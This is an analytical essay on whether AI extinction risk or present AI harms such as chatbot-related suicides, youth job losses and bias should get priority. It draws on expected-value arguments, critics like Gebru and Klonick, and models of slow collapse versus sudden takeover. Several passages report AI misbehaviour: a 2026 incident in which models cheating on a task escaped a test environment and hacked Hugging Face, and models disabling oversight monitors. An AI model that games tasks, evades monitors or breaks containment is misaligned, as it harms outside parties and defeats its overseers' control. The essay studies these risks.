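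Critics have attacked the model's other assumptions. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a constant risk may be much lower than the usual estimates, and notes that most disasters would leave some survivors. Another post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that advanced technology might create an immense amount of welfare quickly, before anything destroys humanity. Thorstad had allowed for some growth, but even if the value of each century rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth less than five times the value of the present century. The reply therefore works only if growth is faster than that.

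Thorstad's criticism greatly weakens the argument based on future generations, at least for anyone who expects the danger to last. As he acknowledges, it does not affect the argument based on people alive today. The 82,000 expected lives in the example are the same whatever happens in the next century.

### Whether the chance is large enough to matter

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Price, a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of AI and extinction as fearmongering. He argued that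 *Nature*'s editors could not have been certain enough that there was no risk to dismiss it when leading researchers were worried, though he did not claim to know that the risk was high.

Price suggested using commercial aviation as a rough standard, with its rate of about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. He thought this was the most risk anyone could accept from a technology that might kill everyone. But a danger can deserve attention under Price's rule without deserving first place. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 820 expected deaths among people now alive. Even if Programme B removed that risk completely, it would save fewer of these people than Programme A.

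The ranking therefore depends on an estimate of the risk, and critics object that nobody has a sound way to make one. Surveys of experts are a poor substitute for a record of past extinctions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* warns that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

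Bostrom replied in 2013 that a risk can be hard to quantify without being small. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty. He added that when a calculation gives a disaster an extremely low probability, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be much larger than that probability. This is a good answer to people who treat the lack of an estimate as an estimate of zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the two programmes, because a tenfold error in either direction matters to that choice.

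The size of the risk also limits how much any programme can reduce it. If the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, Programme B has to remove only one part in 5,000 of that risk. If the chance is one in a million, Programme B is impossible, because it would have to remove ten times as much risk as exists.

Another objection is that even if the estimates are right, expected value is not a good guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are vast. If 10^16 lives are at stake, a scheme with one chance in 500 billion of preventing extinction would save 20,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as Programme A saves for certain. Almost anyone with an implausible scheme could claim odds that good. Philosophers call the willingness to rely on expected value even in such cases "fanaticism", and Bostrom conceded in 2013 that problems with extremely small chances remain unresolved.

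Counting only people alive today avoids the most extreme cases, because a programme then needs to cut the risk by at least 1.2 in a million to beat Programme A. Governments routinely act on small risks. Shulman and Thornley describe how American agencies value safety rules by asking how much people would pay to lower their own chance of dying by about 1 in 10,000. But a road-safety rule that gives millions of people a slightly better chance of survival will almost certainly save some of them, whereas Programme B has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. An official who prefers the certainty of Programme A has not made an arithmetic mistake, though defenders of expected value would say that the official is accepting more expected deaths in exchange for certainty.

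### Whether anyone can lower it

The weakest premise is that people know how to reduce the risk of extinction. Programme B's reduction of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption of the example, and no real programme comes with such a guarantee.

Shulman and Thornley offer one of the most detailed attempts to quantify this case. They propose US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value this benefit at $646 billion, using $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and a discount rate of 7% a year. About 80% of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

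On those assumptions, the measures would pay for themselves only if they lowered the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think the reduction would be nearer 0.5, but both this figure and their lower estimate of 0.1 are their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They also allot only up to $10 billion to AI and most of the rest to biological threats, where vaccines and disease monitoring have a longer record. A reader could accept their conclusion and still be unsure whether the spending on AI would achieve anything.

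Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers only AI. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of average income. Jones then has to assume how well safety spending works. In his main case, half the risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's national income on safety would remove half of that avoidable risk. The best amount to spend in this case is 15.8% of national income each year for a decade. Under a wide range of other assumptions, spending at least 1% is usually justified, even without counting future generations. Where the risk is low and the spending ineffective, the best amount can be zero.

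These calculations show how much safety work would be worth if it succeeded, but MIRI judged that its own research programme had largely failed, and it gave its policy work little chance of saving humanity. Defenders can reply that with billions of lives at stake even a small chance of success is worth pursuing, and that early failures are a normal part of research.

That reply works only if the effort is more likely to help than to harm. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid-deflection research, which some people who worry about extinction oppose because the same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth. Bostrom warned in 2013 that alarm about speculative risks could serve as an excuse for aggression or oppressive security measures, and might increase existential risk overall. Suppose Programme B has a 55% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and a 45% chance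 of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls from 82,000 lives to 8,200, which is less than Programme A's.

### Neglect, and what a priority at the margin means

The first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest and most useful tasks, so the same money does more good when spent on a neglected problem. In 2012, Bostrom searched a database of academic papers and found fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles. His explanation was that a country that pays to make extinction less likely receives only a small part of the benefit. Most of it goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who cannot pay for it.

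AI risk is less neglected now than it was in 2012. By October 2023, as Price noted, the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament had all discussed whether AI could threaten humanity, and MIRI raised more than $16 million in a single winter. Attention from politicians is not the same as useful research, so plenty of valuable work may remain, but an advocate can no longer assume that it does from a count of academic papers in 2012.

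The same reasoning about easy tasks explains why the argument supports giving extinction risk priority for the next sum of money, and does not imply that lesser harms deserve nothing. Suppose a government can make a series of equal grants for work on extinction risk, and the first cuts the risk by 10 in a million. Each later grant achieves half as much as the one before, because the best ideas already have funding. If Programme A could save 10,000 lives with the same sum, and only people alive today count, each of the first four grants would save more expected lives than Programme A. The fifth would save about 5,100, so that money should go to Programme A.

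If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count in full, the government should make 24 grants before it turns to Programme A. A government that reasoned this way would meet resistance from voters long before the 24th grant. Shulman and Thornley say the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it could justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks for very small reductions in risk. They recommend that governments instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and stop spending when the next measure costs more than its benefits to citizens are worth.

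Bostrom's rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, has limits too. He called it a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepted that there are other moral ends. In 2003 he wrote that someone who gives moral weight only to existing people should consider where they are best placed to contribute. A fraud investigator with no talent for AI research might do more good by continuing to catch criminals, even if the next unrestricted donation should go to preventing extinction.

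## The case for putting present harms first

The people who would put present harms first are mostly computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study what companies already do with AI. Many of them think extinction is very unlikely. They also argue that present harms are easier to measure and reduce, that these harms fall on people with little power, and that talk of a future catastrophe helps companies escape responsibility for what they do now.

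### The 2023 replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause for at least six months before training any further systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed the letter within days.

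The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the letter. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) supported a few of the letter's proposals, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, among them the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products generate. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring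 active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), who study technology and its regulation at Oxford, warned in May against science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been describing AI's present risks for years. Later that month, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that the idea lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

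Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the journal had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong, a point Price also made in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. This is a fair criticism of the advice to stop talking about extinction, but it does not show that work on extinction should come before work on present harms.

### Jobs and chatbots

The evidence on employment mostly concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This suggests that French employers are hiring fewer beginners rather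 than dismissing staff. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI may not explain all of the gap elsewhere.

The best-known figures on chatbots and vulnerable users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

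Those figures cover people in distress, whether or not a chatbot harmed them. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have received good advice. Court cases concern harm more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths to which chatbots contributed. The number could be very small compared with 1.2 million, or large enough to justify a major prevention programme.

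### Known victims and remedies one can test

Some present harms have victims whom an investigator can find and interview. A family can describe what a chatbot told their son, and a bank customer can show the records of a fraud. Lost jobs are harder to trace to AI. A graduate who receives forty rejections cannot know which of them, if any, AI caused, and economists can detect the harm only by comparing large groups.

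Remedies for present harms can also be tested. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged that the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% after it changed the model. The company was grading its own work, and it measured what the model wrote rather than whether fewer people hurt themselves. Still, an independent researcher could repeat the test, and a health service could look for an effect on hospital admissions and try something else if it found none.

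That ability to learn from failure is easy to underrate. If Programme A saves only 1,000 people instead of the expected 10,000, officials can discover this and move the money. They would never find out that Programme B had cut the risk of extinction by much less than its designers promised, because humanity will most likely survive either way, so the government could go on paying for useless work for decades.

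Those who rank extinction first reply that this objection confuses what is easy to measure with what is important. A city that spent its whole safety budget on hazards with good statistics would neglect a dam that had never failed. These advocates can also test parts of their own work, for example by checking whether a model disables a simulated oversight system, but they cannot test whether success in such experiments makes extinction less likely. The objection therefore supports preferring work with measurable intermediate results, and it counts more against public campaigns and treaty proposals than against laboratory research.

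Some critics reject the probabilities themselves. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom were "absolutely unscientific", according to Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026). Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Bostrom's reply about the lion in the cave applies to this objection too. Abbass still wants governments to regulate AI.

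### Who bears the harm

Gebru and colleagues thought the people with a say in decisions about AI should include immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. Most of these people gain little from the technology that harms them and can do little to resist it. On many accounts of justice, that gives them a stronger claim to help than the total suffering alone would.

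An advocate of putting extinction first can reply that extinction would kill these people too, and that they could not afford a place in a bunker. The advocate can add that future generations have even less power than gig workers, since they cannot vote, strike or sue. The first argument is strongest if only people now alive count. Once an advocate also counts 10 million billion possible descendants, the claims of any living group become too small to affect the result, which is why Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a "dangerous ideology".

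In a November 2026 interview with Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was not the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, while AI could. That is a sound reason to class the two risks differently under Bostrom's definition, but someone whose home is about to flood would find it a poor reason to work on AI instead. Gebru thinks billionaires worry about AI because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them.

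Privilege may explain why Musk worries, but not why 73% of the American adults in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned too. Nature's complaint about a homogeneous group is better understood as a complaint about who decides, because a panel of executives could rank the risks correctly and still have no right to impose that ranking on everyone else.

### Who answers for what AI does

Gebru and colleagues object to describing AI systems as minds because it gives people the impression that the system acted, rather than the company. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. On this view, if a lender's software rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants, responsibility lies with the people who chose the data, approved the software and profit from it.

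An incident in July 2026 tested this argument. OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from an internal testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on a task. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor, accepts that the attack was real and that safety researchers can plausibly claim it as vindication. But OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test, and she blames the company for failing to contain them. She fears that the idea of a machine too powerful to contain leads legislators to the wrong remedy, such as a compulsory "kill switch". She would prefer incident reporting, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for damage to outsiders, all of which people can support without believing that AI is about to go rogue.

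Klonick's example only partly supports her case, because talk of rogue AI helped to produce a proposal for one of the ordinary rules she wants. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them justified it by saying that powerful systems "can go rogue". By her account, the bill would also require large AI companies to report safety incidents, which is the first item on her list.

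Gebru's recent criticism is about lobbying. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives present their systems as "superintelligent" and ask for self-regulation to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. It helped her case that AI executives had joined President Trump at the White House two days before the broadcast to sign voluntary safety standards, as Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

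Her charge fits those executives much better than MIRI, whose proposed worldwide halt would destroy the companies' plans. It also fits some company warnings better than others. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises governments to take a warning from Anthropic seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that because the public pays for AI and supplies what it runs on, it should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that call their own products an existential risk.

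Advocates of putting extinction first have one good objection to relying on existing law. Liability encourages companies to be careful by making them pay for damage after they cause it. No company could pay for the deaths of a billion people, and after extinction no lawsuit would be possible. Preventing harm on that scale requires rules that apply before a system runs, such as licences or inspections. The objection is a reason to add such rules to liability, but it doesn't support companies that want to replace liability with promises.

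### Criti-hype and sincere alarm

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks on Meta. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is extraordinarily successful at making people buy things. A campaigner who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating that sales pitch, even while criticizing the company.

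In Klonick's reading, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack presented a failure of the company's own controls as the work of an astonishingly capable system, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. She does not think OpenAI staged the attack. Criti-hype describes the effect of a statement, which can advertise a product even when the speaker is frightened of it and the statement is true. For example, if a chemical company admitted that it had accidentally made an unusually deadly gas, the admission would advertise the skill of its chemists, but people living nearby would still be in danger and should leave.

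In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and says that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction. But the idea is older than today's AI industry. Turing and Wiener worried about losing control of machines decades before that industry existed, and MIRI and Bostrom were also writing about superintelligence before then. Companies may well have spread the idea since, and found it useful.

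People who resign to give a warning are harder to dismiss as marketers. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) mentions Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026. Giving up a well-paid job is some evidence of sincerity, though how much depends on what the person does next. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he gave up less than someone who left the industry.

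Sincere warnings can also be wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and considers him a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But Marcus rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and thinks constant attention to it has made things worse. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) considers people who work in the industry less reliable commentators than outsiders. Their forecasts may be less reliable, but outsiders know less about what unreleased models can do.

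The fact that executives stay in their jobs and keep building AI does not show whether they believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. None did. Anthropic says that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would take its place, which is a reason that both sincere and cynical executives could give.

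Support for a slowdown that binds everyone is better evidence, and Anthropic's chief executive was among more than 1,000 technology workers who called for one in July 2026. But a slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. It would be stronger evidence if a company backed rules that cost the leaders money and gave them no advantage over competitors, such as strict liability for damage done by their models. Internal messages would be better still. If a court case revealed executives privately laughing at the danger while warning Congress about it, that would show that those executives didn't believe their own warnings. Messages showing that they were frightened, and said so before there were any shares to sell, would be strong evidence that they did.

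Some outcome should also count against the theory that warnings are marketing. In the interview with Duran, Gebru linked the rise in apocalyptic talk to the companies' plans to sell shares, then said they were using the same talk as an excuse not to sell them. She could be right both times. But if the theory fits whether or not the companies sell shares, their decision cannot be evidence for it.

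### If the risk is real

In 2023, the AI systems on sale could barely complete a long task, and pointing this out was a reasonable answer to warnings about powerful digital minds. That answer is much weaker now. In July 2026, models discovered a previously unknown software flaw, used stolen credentials and carried out tens of thousands of actions against a real company before anyone noticed. Gebru still describes AI systems as "faulty" and "unreliable", and they are, but a system can be both unreliable and powerful, which is part of what frightens people who worry about a loss of control.

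The July attack does not show that extinction is likely. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about the danger for years, told AFP that such fears did not concern current systems and that human misuse was probably the greater risk for the next year or two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for doubt by comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. Someone who accepts their view can put present harms first with little difficulty.

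Putting present harms first is much harder to justify for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, because that amounts to 82 million expected deaths among people now alive. The suffering caused by chatbots and lost jobs would have to be enormous to compare. This person could still give the next grant to suicide prevention, but would need to argue that nobody knows how to lower the 1%, or that reducing present harms does more good for the same money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) took a similar position, advising policymakers to spend most of their limited time on more urgent risks while making sure they understood the existential one. How good that advice is now depends on how much more urgent the existential risk has become over the past year.

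Part of the argument about power holds even if the danger of extinction is real. Such a danger would give everyone a claim to protection, including the people Gebru and colleagues listed, but it would not entitle a few companies to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to private control of AI whether or not extinction is likely. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* takes long-term risks seriously but complains that optimists and pessimists both avoid the question of who is responsible.

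The case for accountability is stronger if existential risk is real. A company that switches off its safeguards and misconfigures its test environment is negligent even if its models can only steal data, and it is far more dangerous if a later model could do something irreversible. Klonick observes that most existing and proposed AI regulation does not cover what companies do with models inside their own laboratories, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. People who expect superintelligence have even more reason than Klonick to want that gap closed.

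## The case for working on both together

Some researchers think the dispute over ranking matters less than it seems, because much of the work that reduces present harms also reduces existential risk. A few add that present harms could build up until they cause an existential catastrophe. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fight fraud and mass surveillance.

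### Early attempts at reconciliation

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on radically transformative AI that might come later. Baum noticed that members of both factions often start from the same principle, that all lives count equally. Someone who applies it to people alive today will find racial bias in criminal sentencing urgent, while someone who applies it to everyone who might ever live may find that bias minor compared with extinction.

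Baum thought it more useful to separate researchers who care how AI affects society from those who build it mainly because it interests them intellectually. Presentists and futurists could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about its effects on society. They could also share technical research, such as how to prevent AI systems from causing accidental harm, and support policies that bring people who understand AI into government. Officials who learned about AI by regulating self-driving cars would be better prepared for more powerful systems.

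Baum advised that in practice it would often be best to emphasise near-term problems, because researchers and policymakers found them more interesting. That plan needs time, and a professional norm that takes a generation to spread is of little use to someone who expects AGI within a decade.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the distant future should take an interest in current policies and collaborations, because these could affect how later AI turns out. They also argued that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

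### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix up

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that researchers used them to refer to four different things that often vary separately: which AI systems cause a harm, when the harm occurs, how certain it is and how severe it is.

| Harm | Systems that cause it | When it comes | Certainty | Severity |
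|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | Today's | Now | Well documented | Losses to individuals |
| Lasting inequality from biased software | Today's | Over decades | Plausible | Whole groups, for generations |
| A pandemic designed with AI | Today's or slightly better | Perhaps within years | Uncertain | Millions of deaths or more |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Far more advanced | Disputed | Disputed | Extinction |

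Lasting inequality is easy to overlook because it fits neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality. The effects of a "near-term" harm can even continue after a "long-term" risk is expected to arrive. A graduate who fails to find a first job in 2026 may still earn less in the 2040s, well after the date by which many MIRI researchers expected AGI.

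The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

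The dispute would continue even if the terms were clearer. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that a central cause of the division may be the tension between prioritizing problems that are certain and prioritizing problems that are extreme. People also disagree about whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and about whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may choose to work on bias even if they accept everything Bostrom says about probabilities.

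### How lesser harms could add up to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives people who fear extinction a more direct reason to care about lesser harms. Most writing on AI and extinction assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden, enormous catastrophe. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2035, which runs roughly as follows:

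1. AI causes many separate harms. Propagandists spread convincing fake videos, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens and automated trading makes markets unstable. Society can cope with any one of these.
2. The harms begin to reinforce each other. Surveillance and fake news destroy trust in governments and the media, for example, while cyberattacks and deceptive financial products weaken the economy.
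3. Institutions lose their resilience, meaning their ability to absorb a shock and recover.
4. A shock comes. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash and riots break out.
5. Governments cannot coordinate a response because they are dealing with crises at home and many citizens no longer believe them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

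This scenario does not require any system to be superintelligent or to try to seize power. In a decisive takeover, by contrast, one system gains access to all the important infrastructure and overrides every human attempt to stop it. This could happen even if banks, courts and newspapers had been working well until then.

The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than Kasirzadeh's paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes Bostrom's 2002 description of a "whimper", in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or core values. In the 2025 paper's own scenario, which needs no sudden shock, AI gradually replaces people as workers, makers of culture and officials, until institutions no longer need people and stop serving their interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this would be hard to prevent at the source, because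 most people want capable AI. Governments would have to focus on how society adopts it and on ensuring that people without jobs can still afford to live.

The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's scenario is the last one. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies and supply chains recovered from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an argument for existential risk must explain why humanity's options would be lost permanently. It expresses the risk that comes through a catastrophe as

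existential risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*)

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent disaster once the catastrophe has happened. If a worldwide collapse has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 99% chance of recovering, the existential risk is 0.1%. Halving the chance of collapse would reduce this to 0.05%, but so would raising the chance of recovery to 99.5%. If Kasirzadeh is right, lesser harms make matters worse in both ways, since they make collapse more likely and recovery harder.

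In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out public resistance. In those scenarios, each harm makes the others worse and almost nobody fights back. In real societies people organise, vote and go on strike, as in the local votes against data centres in the United States. But Jedlička does not assume that public reactions will always be calming. Fear of advanced AI could cause serious disruption before the technology arrives, just as customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

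### Telling slow collapse from sudden takeover

Kasirzadeh proposes testing her hypothesis with computer simulations of how the harms interact. A simulation could show that her scenario is coherent and identify early warning signs, but it would not by itself establish that the scenario is likely, because the result would depend on how strongly the programmer had linked the harms.

Waiting for the disaster would not settle the question either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that vulnerability builds up before even a sudden failure of an interconnected system. Investigators could find both a trigger and a long period of decline, and disagree about which mattered more.

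Recovery times would be more informative. If AI is weakening institutions, hospitals, banks and power companies should take longer to restore service after attacks of similar size, and a failure in one industry should spread to others more often. Researchers could compare countries that adopted AI at different speeds. If fraud and surveillance rose sharply but recovery times stayed the same or fell, that would count against the accumulative hypothesis.

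Evidence for a decisive takeover would come mainly from the AI systems. Researchers would want to know whether a system could copy itself, escape monitoring and acquire money or computing power without help, and whether these abilities improved suddenly from one model to the next. AI systems could develop these abilities even while institutions were working well.

Some events fit both hypotheses. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could be an early sign that companies are losing control of their models, or one more security breach in a society that already has too many. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less likely than the decisive one. That is a reason to investigate the accumulative hypothesis but not evidence for it, and both hypotheses could be true.

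### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that don't

People can support the same law without agreeing about any of this. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. For example, a consumer lawyer and a researcher who fears a loss of control could both want companies to report accidents. The table compares several measures.

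| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people | Shows when systems escape control |
| Independent testing | Finds biased or unsafe products | Finds dangerous abilities before release |
| Liability | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care, but is useless after extinction |
| Security | Protects personal data | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, or for one to escape |
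| Bias audits of products in use | Finds unfair decisions | Little direct effect |
| A halt to frontier development | Leaves existing products in use | Large, if governments can enforce it |

Even a shared measure may need separate designs for the two kinds of risk. The consumer lawyer wants reports of injuries to customers, while the researcher wants to hear about a model that tried to disable its monitor in a laboratory, even if it failed and nobody was hurt. A law that requires reports only after someone suffers damage would not cover that attempt. Similarly, a test of finished products might find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about suicide but would not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

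A government could both halt frontier development and run a programme of bias audits, but the two policies have little in common. A lender could go on using biased software during a halt, and auditing that software would reveal nothing about the next frontier model. The two policies would also compete for staff and legislative time.

Other measures conflict directly. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), small firms and poorer countries can use it without depending on the company, but so can people who want to misuse it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites research showing that attempts to make language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses also suggest different institutions. She thinks strict central control, perhaps with a treaty like the one on nuclear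 weapons, may suit the danger of a takeover, while local oversight bodies would suit harms that accumulate.

Researchers have done little to work out these overlaps and conflicts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and checked 272 of the results by hand. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, although fewer than 2% did so. A paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field, so the 95.4% figure does not measure hostility.

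Definitions can make cooperation harder. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if "AI safety" means only preventing future catastrophes, experts on present harms will be left out of political discussions about it. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

### A regulator with ten inspectors

The Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that immediate and longer-term AI problems compete little for money or talent, because they tend to attract different people. Someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to work on biased algorithms than on superintelligence. This may be true of donors and students choosing a career, but a regulator with a fixed payroll has to choose which problems to assign staff to.

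Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors and two directors. Ana ranks extinction first and wants the inspectors in frontier laboratories. Ben ranks present harms first and wants them to audit lenders and chatbot companies. Each director values an inspector doing the work they prefer at 1 and an inspector doing the work the other prefers at 0. The regulator could also open an incident desk that takes reports from all these companies. Some reports would interest only one director, so each values an inspector on the desk at 0.6. The desk has enough work for four inspectors.

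| Laboratories | Audits | Incident desk | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

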